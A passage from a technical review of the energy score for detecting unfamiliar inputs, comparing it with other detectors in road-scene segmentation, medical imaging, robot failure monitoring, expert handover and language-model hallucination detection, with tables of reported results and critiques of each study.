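Energy alone was slightly worse than geometry alone, but adding it to geometry improved the result by 2.6 percentage points because it detected some of what geometry missed. In the sample scenes, the combined score also covered unfamiliar objects more evenly than the ensemble's score, which was high mostly along borders.

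However, the ensemble did better when the threshold was set to catch nearly every unfamiliar pixel, as a car's designers might want. The test was also easy in some respects. Zhang, Huang and Cao chose a subset without extreme lighting or weather, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms in fog or at night. They excluded the unfamiliar classes only from the training loss, so the training images may still have contained such objects.

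### A new scanner in the hospital

Results in medicine are much worse for energy. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post hoc detectors on three kinds of medical image, with a separate classifier for each:

- On microscope slides of tumours, the classifier distinguished dividing cells from lookalikes and from other tissue.
- In videos of gallbladder surgery, it recognised the instrument in view.
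- On brain scans, it distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition.

For each classifier, Gutbrod and colleagues set aside images that show the same classes but look different, and counted a detector as right when it flagged them. The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD does the opposite and counts a detector as right when it accepts such images. They argue that medical training data is often too scarce for a network to work well on images from new equipment, so a hospital may need a warning when the equipment changes.

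Energy ranked 22nd of the 24 detectors by average AUROC on near-OOD images, which mostly show other diseases, species or instruments. The table compares it with softmax confidence and three detectors that use features. ViM combines energy with the size of the feature vector's component outside the directions in which training features vary most.

| Score | Slides, new scanner | Surgery, smoke | Brain, new scanner or scan type | Near-OOD, average of all three |
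|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| ViM | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The slides are the clearest test of a new scanner, because the imaging device is the main difference from the training images. The energy score barely detected the change. It still ranked tenth of 24 detectors, because all but the last one in the table had an AUROC of 0.60 or less. The brain column averages results for a new scanner and a different type of MRI scan, so we can't tell from it how much the scanner alone reduced the energy score's performance.

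Energy mostly ranked the surgery and brain images the wrong way round. A smoky frame had a higher energy score than a clear one about two-thirds of the time. Reversing the sign would fix these results but ruin others, such as those on the far-OOD images for the slides, where energy reached 0.84.

The surgery classifier's behaviour on robotic instruments suggests how this happens. Its confidence averaged 79% when it labelled a familiar instrument "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to an unfamiliar instrument from another operation. The features of these unfamiliar instruments clustered near those of graspers, so the classifier seems to use that class for tools that don't clearly fit any other.

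The feature-based detectors worked better on the same networks, so the features must have contained information that the logits lacked. With two or three classes, the logits depend on the features along only two or three directions. Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with weights (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) and no bias. An ordinary scan with features (3, 0, 0) and a scan from a new machine with features (3, 0, 8) both get logits of 3 and −3, and so an energy score of 3.0. A detector that uses the features directly would pick up the 8. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, far fewer directions have no effect on the logits. Gutbrod and colleagues also suggest that medical images vary less than ordinary photographs, which may make their features more compact and departures easier to measure, but they leave the cause open.

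The near-perfect results in the last row call for caution. The detector's layer weights were chosen using validation images from the near-OOD sets, and it uses early layers, which respond to colour and texture. It was almost perfect on slides of a different cancer from a different species, scanner and hospital, but did much worse on slides of a different cancer from the same scanner and hospital as the training data. It therefore seems to detect changes in equipment more than changes in disease. A hospital that has just replaced its scanner would get an alarm for nearly every slide, which is useful only if the classifier fails on those slides.

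Adding energy to a feature-based score had mixed effects. On frames with medium smoke, ViM, which combines the two, did worse than Residual, which uses only the feature part. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to energy, whose AUROC on those frames was only 0.24. But over medium and heavy smoke together, ViM had an AUROC of 0.72 and Residual only 0.57.

A new hospital can also bring different patients. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tests normalising flows, a kind of density model, on several shifts in brain scans. The AUROC was 0.94 for a different type of scan but only 0.70 for a different population. It was 0.81 for children's scans and 0.60 for scans from African patients. The result shows that a change of patients can be hard to detect even for a method that models the density directly, though this detector doesn't use energy.

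### Robots without class logits

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Many recent policies learn from human demonstrations and produce movements by diffusion or flow matching, which refine random numbers step by step into a short sequence of actions. These actions are continuous quantities such as positions and angles, so there are no class logits from which to compute the energy score.

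Integrating the policy's probability density over all possible actions would give every input a score of 0, as normalised class probabilities do, so it wouldn't help. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that this density isn't available for diffusion and flow policies.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore look for other numbers that could help predict a failure. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. They compare nine scores, none of which is energy. Their own score comes from a flow model that turns familiar observations into noise with an approximately normal distribution. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, so an observation that becomes (0.5, −1, 0.8) scores about 1.9, which is ordinary, while one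 that becomes (3, −4, 1) scores 26 and counts as unfamiliar. The threshold changes during the task because the normal range of the score differs between steps, such as reaching for a towel and folding it.

They found learned scores like this one more accurate than scores computed directly from the policy's actions. But an unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. In one of their tests, a robot that had learned to clean up spills with white and grey towels could still succeed with a green one.

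Römer and colleagues try to avoid alarms in such cases with FIPER, which warns of failure only when the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are also uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, they train one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is good on observations from successful runs and usually poor on others, so the gap between the two networks' outputs serves as the score. Both networks take the policy's encoding of the images as input.

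To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples several action sequences for the same observation and computes their entropy, which is high when the samples are spread over many different actions. Variance would be misleading. If five of ten samples steer left around an obstacle, at −1, and five steer right, at +1, the variance is 1, although the samples follow two clear plans. If the ten samples are spread evenly from −0.9 to 0.9, the variance is only 0.33, although they follow no clear plan and some lead straight into the obstacle. With ten equal bins, the entropy is 0.7 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

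FIPER adds up each score over a short time window and compares the total with a threshold set from successful runs. Requiring both the unfamiliarity and uncertainty scores to exceed their thresholds can reduce false alarms and never adds any, but it misses failures that trigger only one warning. If unfamiliarity exceeded its threshold in 95% of failures and uncertainty in 90%, requiring both would catch between 85% and 90% of failures.

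Another approach looks for contradictory actions. A policy that plans several steps ahead replans before finishing the current plan, so consecutive plans overlap. A method called STAC measures how much they disagree where they overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) pairs STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress on its task, because consistent actions can still fail to accomplish it.

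### Monitors that read the policy's features

Several monitors now use the policy's internal features. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on features from successful and failed runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a Mahalanobis distance, which worked better with a separate mean and covariance for each token position than with one shared set.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses only successful runs to fit a linear function that predicts from the features how much of the task remains. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, 25% of the task should remain at step 150. If the function predicts 60%, the robot is 35 percentage points behind. A large enough gap raises the alarm.

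The comparison between this probe and earlier monitors used 600 simulated runs of a policy called π0.5, half of them failures. The last column shows results when each monitor was trained on three of the six tasks and tested on the other three. The figures are AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Monitor | Known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, trained on failures too | 0.93 | 0.90 |
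| Progress probe | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| FAIL-Detect, flow model on features | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FIPER, unfamiliar observations only | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, uncertain actions only | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two scores based on familiarity performed much worse on new tasks, where every observation is somewhat unfamiliar whether or not the robot succeeds. Action uncertainty remained effective, which supports FIPER's use of both signals, although Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them only separately.

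On a real robot arm, the evidence is less clear. The reported average AUROC across six tasks, this time for telling failed moments from successful ones, is 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect's flow model. But the six printed results for each monitor average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for the flow model, which reverses the order. With new tasks, the printed results match the reported averages, and the probe is ahead by 0.81 to 0.69. Each task had only 20 test runs, so single results may be quite unreliable. The probe did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans, where a failure may be a few spilled beans that hardly change the policy's input.

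*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a monitor designed to explain failures as well as detect them. MIND breaks the policy's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It labels the features that reliably coincide with an event, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". If the policy commands the gripper to close while "gripper near bowl" is still inactive, MIND reports that the gripper closed too early.

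For π0.5 in simulation, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that read all the activations, and it raised half as many false alarms. On a physical robot, its best version caught 8 of 11 failures in one task, with one false alarm. The explanations were less reliable. For OpenVLA, another policy, they were right about the kind of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

OpenVLA writes each action as tokens chosen from a fixed list, as a language model chooses words. It therefore has logits, from which an energy score could be computed for every action. Energy might suit this better than softmax confidence, because splitting the probability between two neighbouring tokens that move the arm almost identically lowers confidence but not energy. For the same reason, energy would not reveal a dangerous split between moving left and moving right.

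It is still unknown whether energy on action tokens predicts a robot's failures, and two recent studies of OpenVLA do not settle the question. Ahmed and colleagues compare MIND with a monitor on the full activations. *VLA-Scope* (2026) lists energy among the common OOD scores, but trains classifiers to recognise seven known kinds of disturbance and uses a separate predictor for the risk of failure.

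### Handing control to an expert

Most of these experiments stop once the alarm is raised. MIND, for example, offers no way to recover from the failure it reports. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests what an agent can do next, and includes the energy score in its tests. An agent, the novice, has mastered some training tasks and then faces harder or different ones. At every step it can act or let an expert act, and it can take back control later. The 19 environments include mazes, video games and simulated robot arms.

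An agent loses reward when it asks an expert for help. If the expert earns an average reward of 0.1 per step and the penalty is set at 50%, the agent loses 0.05 for each step under the expert's control. Danesh and colleagues vary the penalty and combine the results into one number, so an agent can't do well just by asking all the time.

The novice asks for help when a score computed from its action logits falls below a threshold. The five scores tested are energy, the largest logit, softmax confidence, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and entropy. (The paper describes its energy score as the negative of the log-sum. Taken literally, this would make the novice ask for help in the most familiar situations, but the name it uses, NegEnergy, suggests the usual sign.)

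The novice never meets the expert in training, so the threshold is chosen using a substitute pair. A weaker novice is trained on fewer tasks, the real novice acts as its expert, and the threshold that works best for this pair is selected. Testing thresholds under the true conditions instead would have improved the results only slightly in most environments.

The logit scores as a group clearly beat Deep SVDD, a detector that learns the normal range of its inputs, in 10 of the 19 environments, but the main results don't single out energy. No method was best in more than three environments. In several, asking for help at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods.

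| Setting | How energy did | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Road scenes | About level with feature geometry, and useful in combination | The test ends with a map of scores |
| Medical images | 22nd of 24 detectors on near-OOD images | The test ends with a score for each image |
| Robot arms | Can't be computed for most of these policies | The tests measure whether and when the alarm comes |
| Agents with an expert | One of five logit scores that did fairly well as a group | A simulated expert takes over, at a price |

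Which of the five logit scores is used may matter less than the information they all leave out. To find out how good a handover rule could be, Danesh and colleagues trained such rules directly on the test tasks with the expert present. In 15 of the 19 environments, the rules did better when given the scene itself than when given only the novice's features or action probabilities. A novice trained only to act seems to learn little about when it needs help, and a threshold on its logits can't add that missing information.

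## Does the score carry over to language models?

The energy score requires a logit for each class, which text classifiers produce just as image classifiers do. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) tests the score on requests to a digital assistant. The assistant sorts each request into a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or booking a flight. If it fails to recognise that a request is outside the list, it may carry out the wrong action.

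A recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, was trained on CLINC, a collection of short requests covering 150 intents. The test set had 4,500 requests that fit one of these intents and 1,000 that fit none. F1 combines the share of those 1,000 requests that are flagged with the share of flags that are correct.

| Score | Outside requests caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 41% | 0.45 |
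| Mahalanobis | 64% | 0.66 |
| Energy | 68% | 0.70 |
| Energy, after training with 100 outside requests | 74% | 0.74 |

From these figures, about 71% of the energy score's flags were correct, compared with 49% for softmax confidence. Both measures depend on the threshold, so a better threshold for softmax confidence might have narrowed the gap. The last row uses a training loss that penalises a pair of requests unless the outside request's energy is at least 19 higher than the other's. This loss sets only a minimum gap between the two energies, whereas Liu and colleagues set a level for each.

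The energy score doesn't always work as well with text classifiers. Li and colleagues gave BART sentence pairs from two test sets, and on one of them energy did no better than a random score.

### One score for every token

A model that writes text is also a classifier, but its classes are the tokens of its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. At each position $t$ it computes a logit $f_t(v)$ for every token $v$ and then picks one. The energy score at that position is

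$$S_t = \log \sum_{v=1}^{V} e^{f_t(v)}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. An answer of $n$ tokens has $n$ scores, and the simplest way to combine them is to take the average:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t$$

$S_t$ depends only on the text before position $t$. After "The capital of Italy is", the score is the same whether the model writes "Rome" or "Sydney", so it can't show which is wrong. A wrong token can affect only the scores that follow it, and averaging hides a brief change. If 99 tokens score 20 and one scores 10, the average is 19.9.

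Uncertainty is more common in text than in image classification, because many different words could begin the next sentence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this uncertainty can raise the negative energy as much as 11.5 above the largest logit.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as in-distribution. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *At the Edge of Understanding* that OOD data are hard to define for a model trained on an enormous amount of text. Such text covers most subjects and styles, and it includes many false statements. A popular misconception may appear in it thousands of times, so even a perfect measure of familiarity wouldn't separate true answers from false ones. Yet most recent work on energy in language models aims to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers.

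Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the energy score, with a temperature of 0.7, as a baseline in *D²HScore*. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers, first for the energy score and then for softmax confidence, both averaged over tokens. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, TheoremQA harder problems based on theorems, MMLU multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and Belebele reading-comprehension questions. The two models marked DS learned from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write out long reasoning.

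| Model | GSM8K | TheoremQA | MMLU | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.44 |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 0.70 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.57 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.47 / 0.45 |
| DS-Llama-8B | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| DS-Qwen-7B | 0.54 / 0.63 | 0.42 / 0.50 | – | – |

Energy averaged 0.62 over these 16 tests and softmax confidence averaged 0.60. Energy did better in ten tests, but by a wide margin only with Llama3.1-8B, and it was below chance in four. The high values for DS-Llama-8B may have little to do with whether its answers were true. Ding and colleagues cut off every output at 1,024 tokens, and a reasoning model that hadn't finished by then would get no credit, so the scores may partly have detected unfinished answers.

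Their own method uses the tokens' internal representations instead of the logits. It measures how widely these spread within each layer and how far the most important ones move from layer to layer. It averaged 0.72 and beat energy in 15 of the 16 tests.

### The chosen token's logit and Semantic Energy

Some researchers use "energy" for the logit of the token that the model actually wrote, with its sign reversed. If $y_t$ is that token and $p_t(y_t)$ its probability, the softmax formula gives

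$$f_t(y_t) = \log p_t(y_t) + S_t$$

The chosen token's logit is its log-probability plus the energy score. Unlike the energy score alone, it does distinguish "Rome" from "Sydney".

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to fix a flaw in an earlier method, semantic entropy. That method asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0 and the method treats them as reliable, even though the model may be repeating a mistake. For Qwen3-8B on CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese, the reported results imply that about 44% of such unanimous answers were wrong.

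Suppose the model gives $m$ answers, and answer $i$ has $n_i$ tokens. The Semantic Energy of a group $C$ is then

$$E(C) = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} f_t\big(y_t^{(i)}\big)$$

A low energy indicates a reliable answer. The formula divides by the total number of answers, not the number in the group, so agreement also lowers the energy as long as the logits are positive. If all five answers agree and their logits average 18, the energy is −18. If only three of the five agree and their logits average 25, the energy is −15, which counts as less reliable.

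The table gives AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. The last column covers only questions with unanimous answers, where semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.50. TriviaQA is a set of English trivia questions.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
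| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and FPR95 was still between 64% and 75%. They don't show that raw logits are better than probabilities, because the main comparison is only with semantic entropy, and the average log-probability of the tokens would also vary between sets of unanimous answers.

Ma, Pan and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies, because the training loss doesn't fix their scale. But multiplying the logits by a constant does change the loss. Adding the same constant to every logit does not, as in image classifiers, and in a language model that constant can be different at every token.

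### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare two numbers from consecutive steps, the logit of a token when the model writes it and the log-sum at the next position. The spilled energy is their difference:

$$D_t = S_{t+1} - f_t(y_t)$$

(The paper's definition gives this difference with both signs. The sign here fits its statement that wrong answers tend to have higher values.)

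They argue that the two numbers should be equal because each can represent the energy of the text up to and including token $t$. But a language model can be perfectly accurate without this equality, because adding a constant to all the logits at any step leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the two numbers did match, the log-sum would have to fall throughout the text, dropping at each token by that token's surprise, $-\log p_t(y_t)$.

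Substituting the earlier formula for the chosen token's logit shows what the difference contains:

$$D_t = -\log p_t(y_t) + (S_{t+1} - S_t)$$

Spilled energy is the token's surprise plus the change in the energy score from one position to the next. Invented numbers for the question about Italy illustrate this.

| Token | Log-sum before | Logit | Surprise | Log-sum after | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
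| Rome | 20 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 21 | 1.1 |
| Sydney | 20 | 12 | 8 | 19.5 | 7.5 |

Here "Sydney" gets the higher value only because of its surprise, which comes from an ordinary probability. The log-sum rises by 1 after "Rome" and falls by 0.5 after "Sydney", which narrows the gap between the two answers from 7.9 to 6.4. This change in the log-sum is the new part of the method, but the main results don't show how much it adds, because they compare spilled energy with the raw logit and not with surprise alone.

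Minut and colleagues tested the measure on nine sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentence pairs. They scored only the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome", and kept the highest or lowest value when there were several. The probes in the table are small classifiers trained on the model's activations, each on one of the nine sets, and tested on all of them. The figures are average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

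| Model | Chosen token's logit | Log-sum, highest | Log-sum, lowest | Probes | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-3 Instruct | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Spilled energy needs no training and did best on three of the four models, but probes outperform it when they can train on the right task. For LLaMA-3 Instruct, a probe averaged 0.86 when tested on the same set of questions it had trained on.

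The averages for the log-sum hide a serious problem, which is that a high value is a good sign in some cases and a bad sign in others. On the film reviews, LLaMA-3 Instruct had an AUROC of 0.86 in the "highest" version and 0.14 in the "lowest", and the two figures add up to 1 for every model. The answers there are probably single tokens, so both versions would be using the same number and could differ only in whether they treat a high value as good or bad. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the "highest" version had an AUROC of 0.90 for LLaMA-3 Instruct but 0.11 for LLaMA-3 without instruction training. A team using the log-sum would therefore need labelled answers to find out whether a high value is a good sign.

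Spilled energy was steadier, and its lowest AUROC in the 36 tests was 0.43. It did well on trivia, scoring 0.79 to 0.92. On Winogrande and Winobias, which test whom or what a word refers to, it was mostly close to chance.

It also depends on finding the answer tokens first, which Minut and colleagues do by prompting the model for a brief answer. They report that this step improved spilled energy by 24%. Without it, the average would be 0.49 if the 24% is in percentage points, or 0.59 if it is a relative gain. Commas, full stops and the first words of sentences often cause false alarms because many tokens could plausibly come next.

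### Unfamiliar prompts and sparse autoencoders

The score that Suresh and colleagues propose is closer to the original purpose, since they want to know how unusual a prompt is for the model. But it doesn't use the logits at all. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the model's activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. If $h$ is the vector of activations for a token, $a_i$ the strength of feature $i$, and $\hat{h}$ the autoencoder's reconstruction, their energy score is

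$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i a_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active in that data. A high score means the input is unfamiliar. A feature of strength 2 that is active 1% of the time adds 9.2 to the score, while one that is active half the time adds nothing. The score rises when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations badly or uses rare features to represent them.

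To be sure which inputs were unfamiliar, Suresh and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on simple children's stories without typos, then added typos to the test stories. The average score was 527.9 on clean text and 568.7 when half the words had a typo. When only a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped heavily with those of the training text. The score barely correlated with entropy or Mahalanobis distance, and it was better than either at choosing texts for further training. Training on the 30% of texts with the highest scores gave a loss over 3% lower than training on the 10% with the lowest.

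Typos are a covariate shift. People usually still want an answer to a misspelled question, so flagging it is useful only if the model does worse on it, which it often does. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features rose with the number of typos, but this experiment doesn't show that the energy score predicts which answers are wrong.

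Suresh and colleagues also looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They chose the 100 features most strongly correlated with success. Successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3, but some difference was to be expected given how they chose the features.

### Other quantities with the same name

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, use energy to check whether a response obeys the developer's instructions when the user's instructions conflict with them. For example, a developer may require answers in a certain format and a user may ask for another. Their detector, ELCD, combines the activations of the response's last token with the average over the whole response, and feeds them to a small network with two outputs, $g_1$ and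 $g_2$. The energy is

$$E = -\log\left(e^{g_1} + e^{g_2}\right)$$

This is the usual formula, but the two outputs aren't logits of the language model. Ma, Wu and colleagues train the small network on labelled responses to give violations a higher energy, so ELCD is a supervised classifier that could have used a single output. On Mistral-7B, its FPR95 was 2.7% for kinds of instruction it had trained on and 16.6% for new kinds. This is evidence that the activations contain information about violations, but little evidence on whether ordinary logits do.

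Other papers use "energy" even more loosely, so results for one kind of energy are not evidence for another. *The Energy of Falsehood* (2026) also has a "Semantic Energy", but defines it as the probability that a claim contradicts a version of itself that a diffusion model has reconstructed from noise. *HalluField* (2025) defines the free energy of a set of responses as an internal energy minus temperature times entropy, and looks at how it changes with the temperature. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) does use the log-sum over the vocabulary, but to choose which layer of a vision-language model should produce the next word.

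### Whether the unnormalised part helps

Liu and colleagues preferred energy to softmax confidence because normalising the logits removes their overall level. We can test this directly in language models by comparing a text's average log-probability with its average raw logit, which differ only by the average of $S_t$.

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) made this comparison on 1,323 scientific papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, a model read the background and research question, then scored 16 hypotheses, including the paper's own. Guessing would put the paper's own hypothesis first 6% of the time. Across seven open models and both scores, it came first in 33.0% of cases. GPT-5, prompted to rank the hypotheses instead, put it first in 16.6%.

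The best result, 53.1%, came from the raw logits of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. But that combination was picked from 14 after the results were known, and raw logits helped some models a lot and failed for others. Rajwal and colleagues do not establish why. A model can also succeed at the task by scoring the published wording as more natural than the alternatives, which isn't the same as judging that a hypothesis is true.

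The original argument for the energy score still holds well for text classifiers, where the question is whether an input belongs to one of a fixed set of classes. For generated text, the level of the logits is sometimes useful, but there is no reliable rule for interpreting it. When the aim is to recognise text from another domain, the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained version is easier to interpret, because it compares the fine-tuned model with a specific alternative.

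The score also takes little compute for language models, provided that the logits are available. Rajwal and colleagues couldn't compute either score for GPT-5 because its interface doesn't expose them. Even log-probabilities aren't enough to compute energy, since the provider has already subtracted $S_t$ from every logit and the user can't recover it.
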